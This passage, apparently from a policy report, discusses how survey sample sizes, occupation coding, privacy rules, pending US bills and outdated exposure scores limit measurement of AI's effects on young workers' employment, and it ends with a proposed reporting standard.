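The CPS reaches about one in every 2,200 members of the labour force, so it can detect the rise from 5% to 7% in a single month only in groups of about 4.8 million people or more. Six age bands, two sexes and three levels of exposure make 36 groups, which is about the most the survey can handle even if the groups are equally large. The real limit is lower, because some households don't answer and neighbours tend to resemble each other. If that resemblance increased the variance by half, each group would need 3,300 people in the sample.

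The whole sample is large enough to detect a change of about 0.3 percentage points in the national unemployment rate between two independent months. The decline in young Americans' share of exposed jobs could have raised that rate by at most 0.1 points, which is too little to detect.

Tests for unequal treatment need even larger groups. Detecting a difference between job-loss rates of 8% and 10% takes about 3,200 women and 3,200 men in the same occupation. The invented company of clerks and technicians had 800 female and 200 male clerks, so a difference of that size among them could easily be due to chance.

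### When coarser figures are more accurate

Wrong occupation codes distort figures most for small groups. Suppose a country has 1,000 young programmers and 9,000 young clerks, and 5% of each group are recorded under the other's code. The records then show 1,400 programmers, of whom 450 are really clerks. If a fifth of the programmers lose their jobs and no clerks do, the recorded number of programmers falls to 1,210, a drop of 14% instead of 20%. The combined figure for both occupations correctly shows a 2% fall.

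Employers can also change how they use the codes. Norway's classification has stayed the same since 2021, but Hernæs and Kostøl warn that employers may reclassify ambiguous job titles as AI changes the work. That would look like a loss of jobs in one occupation and a gain in another.

In *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960), the economists Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches made a general case for combining units. Separate equations for each unit should predict a total better than a single equation does, but only if the separate equations are correct. In practice nobody knows the correct equations, and errors in them can make the detailed forecast worse than the simple one. For example, an analyst who forecasts the numbers of sales assistants and customer service representatives separately will get both wrong if shops start calling their sales assistants customer service representatives,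 while a forecast for the two together needs no correction. The argument applies to predicting totals, so it doesn't help find out what happened to a particular group, such as young programmers.

Effects can also spill over from one group to another. Suppose 1,000 young people have exposed jobs and 1,000 have other jobs. Employers cut 100 of the exposed jobs, and all 100 people find work in the other group. Employment falls by 10% in exposed jobs and rises by 10% elsewhere, so exposed jobs are 18% below where they would be if they had kept pace (900 instead of 1,100), even though all 2,000 young people still have work. Part of the 19% gap in the American payroll data could have arisen this way. Total employment among young workers would describe this situation better than the gap does, though it would miss any loss of pay.

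Finally, testing 45,000 cells at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 2,250 false alarms every month even if nothing had changed. Lowering the significance threshold to correct for this raises the required sample from 2,200 to about 9,200 people per cell, or more than 400 million people in total, which exceeds the population of the United States.

But a coarse group is useful only if the work within it is similar. Among Norwegians aged 21 to 30, the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI is mostly IT, sales and finance jobs in the private sector, but mostly public administration in the public sector. Hernæs and Kostøl therefore neither combine nor compare the two sectors.

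### Getting more from small groups

Pollsters estimate opinion in small groups with multilevel regression and poststratification, and the same method works for employment. A model predicts the rate in each cell from characteristics such as occupation, age and sex. The estimate for the cell is then a compromise between its own data and the prediction:

$$\hat p_c=\lambda_c\,\bar y_c+(1-\lambda_c)\,\hat m_c,\qquad \lambda_c=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_c^2/n_c}$$

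In cell $c$, $\bar y_c$ is the observed rate, $\hat m_c$ the predicted rate, $n_c$ the number of people surveyed and $\sigma_c^2$ the variance between individuals. The term $\tau$ is the typical size of the difference between true and predicted rates.

Suppose a survey includes 20 women aged 22 to 25 in customer service, of whom four (20%) are unemployed. The model predicts 8%, and $\tau$ is 3 percentage points. The cell's own data get a weight of about 0.2, so the estimate is 10.4%. With 2,000 women and the same observed rate, the weight would be 0.96 and the estimate 19.5%. In the poststratification step, the analyst weights each cell's estimate by the cell's size in a census, which corrects for groups that answered less often.

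This caution makes the method less useful for early warning. If the true rate among these women has jumped to 20%, the estimate from a small sample will miss most of the jump, because the method treats an unusual result in one cell as probably due to chance. It works best for groups that behave much like their neighbours.

Pooling several months of data enlarges the sample, but changes show up later. If a group's unemployment rate jumps from 5% to 7% and stays there, a 12-month average takes six months to reach 6%. Pooling also adds less information than the number of months suggests, because the CPS interviews the same households for several months in a row. A year of data covers fewer than four times as many different households as a single month.

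Linking records can add detail without new interviews. The Danish researchers matched their surveys to government registers, so they had to ask workers about chatbots but not about pay. American employers already report wages to state governments, but usually without occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention Census Bureau research that used administrative data and found patterns broadly consistent with theirs by age and industry. Patterns at that level can't show whether programmers or receptionists were responsible.

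At a Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, asked for wage records to include workers' occupations. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), she also wanted to link business surveys to firms' actual hiring and wages, so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. But even if a register of millions were matched to 25,000 survey answers, researchers would still know about AI use for only 25,000 people.

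Questions about tasks can reveal differences within occupations, but the answers depend on the wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Pew's survey a month earlier found that 40% of employed men and 35% of employed women used chatbots for work. The Census Bureau defines AI more broadly, and a list of tasks may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. At the hearing, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center urged Congress to standardise definitions for similar reasons.

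The easiest remedy is to choose the groups in advance. An office that followed 15 occupations and two age groups would have 30 groups. After correcting for 30 tests, it would need about 4,500 people in each group, or 134,000 in all, which is too many for one month of the CPS but well within the size of a payroll sample or national register. A fixed list would miss effects in occupations outside it. To find those, the office could search all occupations in one set of data and add a new group only if the effect appears again in separate data.

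### Privacy limits on small cells

A table cell with three people can reveal somebody's salary or job loss. Norway's research platform therefore withholds cells with fewer than five people. Hernæs and Kostøl treat the missing cells as zero in some of their estimates, so an occupation that shrinks from five young workers to four would appear to lose all of them. They checked their results against individual records and found that the rule didn't explain the main pattern.

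Hiding one cell is often not enough. If a table hides the number of women but shows that a county has 43 roofers, 40 of them men, readers can work out that the other three are women. The office then has to hide the number of men or the total as well. The hidden cells tend to contain women in male-dominated trades, ethnic minorities and people in small towns, the workers whom broad averages already represent poorly.

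AI companies have similar rules. Mouchel and colleagues say Anthropic's minimum of 100 observations per task protects privacy as well as reliability. They say this minimum equals about 0.0025% of traffic, which implies a sample of about four million observations.

Secure access avoids some of this loss. On Norway's platform, researchers can analyse individual-level registers remotely but can export only aggregated tables. They can therefore fit a model to cells too small to publish, although the published result still has to describe larger groups.

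### What American agencies collect

The CPS already produces a monthly unemployment rate broken down by age, race and gender. As Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, the rate counts only people without a job who have looked for one in the past month. Someone who stops looking is no longer counted. The survey's response rates are also declining, and the planned improvements include letting people answer online, according to the *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

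The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month to estimate job totals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* describes such reports as critical for understanding AI's effects, but also discusses their limits. Since October 2023, the Census Bureau has published frequent figures on firms' use of AI from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. These figures can show which industries adopt AI, but not which workers within a firm use it.

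FedScoop (2026) reports that the American Time Use Survey will include new questions about AI for two years, starting in January 2027. The Bureau invited comments on the questions in the Federal Register. The survey has recently interviewed only about 8,000 people a year, so it could describe how graduates and other workers use AI, but not how a group as small as young women in customer service uses it.

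Some lawmakers want AI questions in the CPS itself. In a letter published by Sen. Young's office in March 2026, nine senators suggest supplements with questions about specific tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes three short monthly questions, including whether people use generative AI for work and how often. The monthly questions would take respondents little time and track changes closely, while an occasional supplement could show what people use AI for.

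### Bills that would collect more

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work introduced in Congress in the year to March 2026, and more have followed. Several would create new data:

- The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would track moves between occupations, add AI questions to five federal surveys, and make employers state in mass-layoff notices what percentage of the job losses AI caused.
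- The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* would let AI providers and their business customers volunteer figures on how people use AI.
- The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, would require a monthly employer survey of job openings, hiring and departures, and quarterly figures on firms' AI use.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) would make listed companies and federal agencies report layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining that are substantially due to AI.
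- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), or AWARE Act, would tell the Bureau of Labor Statistics to start collecting statistics on AI use at work within 18 months.
- New York's AI Labor Information Act would make listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees report jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

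| Bill | Breakdown it specifies | Frequency | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARE Act | At least 15 detailed occupations, for job moves | At least one quarter a year | Senate hearing, July 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Broad task by state or metropolitan area, and by age range | When companies choose to submit data | Introduced, April 2026 |
| AI DATA Act | Industry, occupation and area | Monthly, for hiring and departures | Introduced, June 2026 |
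| Clarity Act | Industry | Quarterly | Introduced in the House, June 2026 |
| AWARE Act | None | Not specified | Approved by a House committee, June 2026 |
| New York act | Sector, region and business size | Yearly | Passed by the legislature, unsigned in late August 2026 |

The AWARE Act has advanced furthest of the federal bills. It passed committee 19 to 14, in a vote that the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts* describes as largely along party lines. The office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Walberg, says there is no consistent or timely way to measure how employers use AI. Workplace Privacy Report (2025) described a Senate version of the Clarity Act in November 2025, and the bill reached the U.S. House on 18 June 2026. Any of these federal bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress meets,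 and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Most of these bills would not have revealed the change among young workers. Employers mainly hired fewer young people, which a count of layoffs misses. The Clarity Act covers posts that were filled in the previous quarter and that the company decides not to refill, but not jobs that a company never created. Its reports would also include industry codes but not occupations or ages. The AI DATA Act could show a fall in the hiring of programmers, but its text doesn't call for data on age either.

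The Workforce Transparency Act comes closest to what the evidence supports on this point. It would set up a working group to develop public data that combine age with occupation, to study entry-level workers. Its usage figures would be less helpful because the government could not attribute published data to any particular provider. Users of the database therefore could not tell whether a trend came from workers changing their habits or from a different mix of products, and they could not reweight each product's users to match the workforce. The PREPARE Act handles this better on paper, since its voluntary data programme must develop methods to identify and reduce selection bias.

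GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A company that loses customers, adopts a chatbot and cuts 50 jobs in the same quarter may have no good way to tell how many of those cuts AI caused. It may also prefer to give its investors one explanation and its staff another. The PREPARE Act allows a good-faith estimate and requires the Labor Department to issue guidance, which may make the estimates more consistent but can't make them correct.

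Delay is another weakness. Under the PREPARE Act, the first figures on moves between occupations are due 18 months after the law takes effect. The bill also authorises no new money for the survey questions. A critic of the New York act, quoted in the National Law Review, objects that AI changes considerably within a reporting year and suggests that the state work with AI companies to get data faster. Data from these companies would have the same selection problems as usage logs, so they could supplement employers' reports but not replace them.

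### When scores and task lists go out of date

Mouchel and colleagues point out that economists were still using exposure scores from 2023 in 2026, partly because nobody designed the original exercise to be repeated. Their rubric is based on an AI agent that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own account, whereas the original was based on a model that could read only 2,000 words. They repeat their measurement on a schedule and store every rating, so anyone can compare two editions task by task.

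Updating the scores creates a new problem because it changes which occupations count as exposed. Suppose the most exposed group consists of occupations A and B, with 1,000 workers each. A shrinks to 900 and B stays the same, so employment in the group falls by 5%. New scores then replace B with occupation C, which has grown from 1,000 to 1,200. The group now appears to have grown by 5%, although the update didn't change employment in any occupation.

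Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar difficulty when they update the basket of goods. They can calculate the index with both the old and new baskets for a period of overlap, and exposure researchers can do the same with old and new scores. A series with fixed scores tracks the same occupations over time, while one with current scores tracks the occupations that AI can affect now. Early warning requires current scores, because an occupation that became exposed in 2026 may look safe by 2023 scores.

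Task lists also become outdated. If AI drafts a clerk's letters and the clerk checks them, the clerk's main task is now checking, which an old list may not include. The AWARE Act mentions new duties and job titles among the things current statistics don't measure well. Yet a September 2026 Senate bill that would require a national workforce strategy leaves O\*NET reform for later, according to *Budd and Blunt Rochester bill seeks one plan* (Rijo, 2026).

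Better tests of AI would help keep scores current. The PREPARE Act would fund a prize for benchmarks that measure how well AI can automate or assist with particular tasks or occupations. It calls for the organisers to avoid tests whose answers may be in the models' training data, and tests so easy that every new model soon gets full marks.

Even a current list leaves out how tasks depend on each other. Hernæs and Kostøl summarise an argument by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that automating some tasks can make a worker more valuable by freeing time for the rest. Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla add that jobs built around one or two tasks may be at risk even if their average exposure is low, while jobs with many connected tasks may gain from AI. To test these claims, a monitoring system would need to record which tasks each person does.

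### A reporting standard

The following list is an original synthesis of the evidence on aggregation, and no statistical agency has adopted it. Anyone who publishes a figure on AI and a group of workers should state:

1. **The unit.** Did the researchers measure individuals, or give each person the average of an occupation? If they used averages, the figure cannot describe differences within occupations.
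2. **The score.** Give the index, its date, the AI system it assumes and the credit for software that doesn't exist yet. Report any count above a cut-off at two or more other cut-offs.
3. **The comparison.** Give the overall gap first, then the gap within occupations, with the weights used for each.
4. **The missing people.** Say who is outside the data, such as the self-employed or users of other chatbots, and how many workers of each group dropped out when occupation codes didn't match.
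5. **The cell size.** Give the number of people in each group and a margin of error, and say which cells privacy rules removed.
6. **The search.** Say how many groups the researchers compared, and whether they chose this one before seeing the results.
7. **The grouping.** Repeat the result with broader occupations and with occupations sorted on a different principle.

A short version for an invented country could read: "Employment of women aged 22 to 25 in customer service fell by 8% in the year to June (margin of error 3 points), based on payroll records of 9,400 women. This was one of 30 groups we chose in advance. Employment of men of the same age in the same occupation fell by 7%. The records exclude the self-employed, and we can't tell from them whether AI caused the decline."
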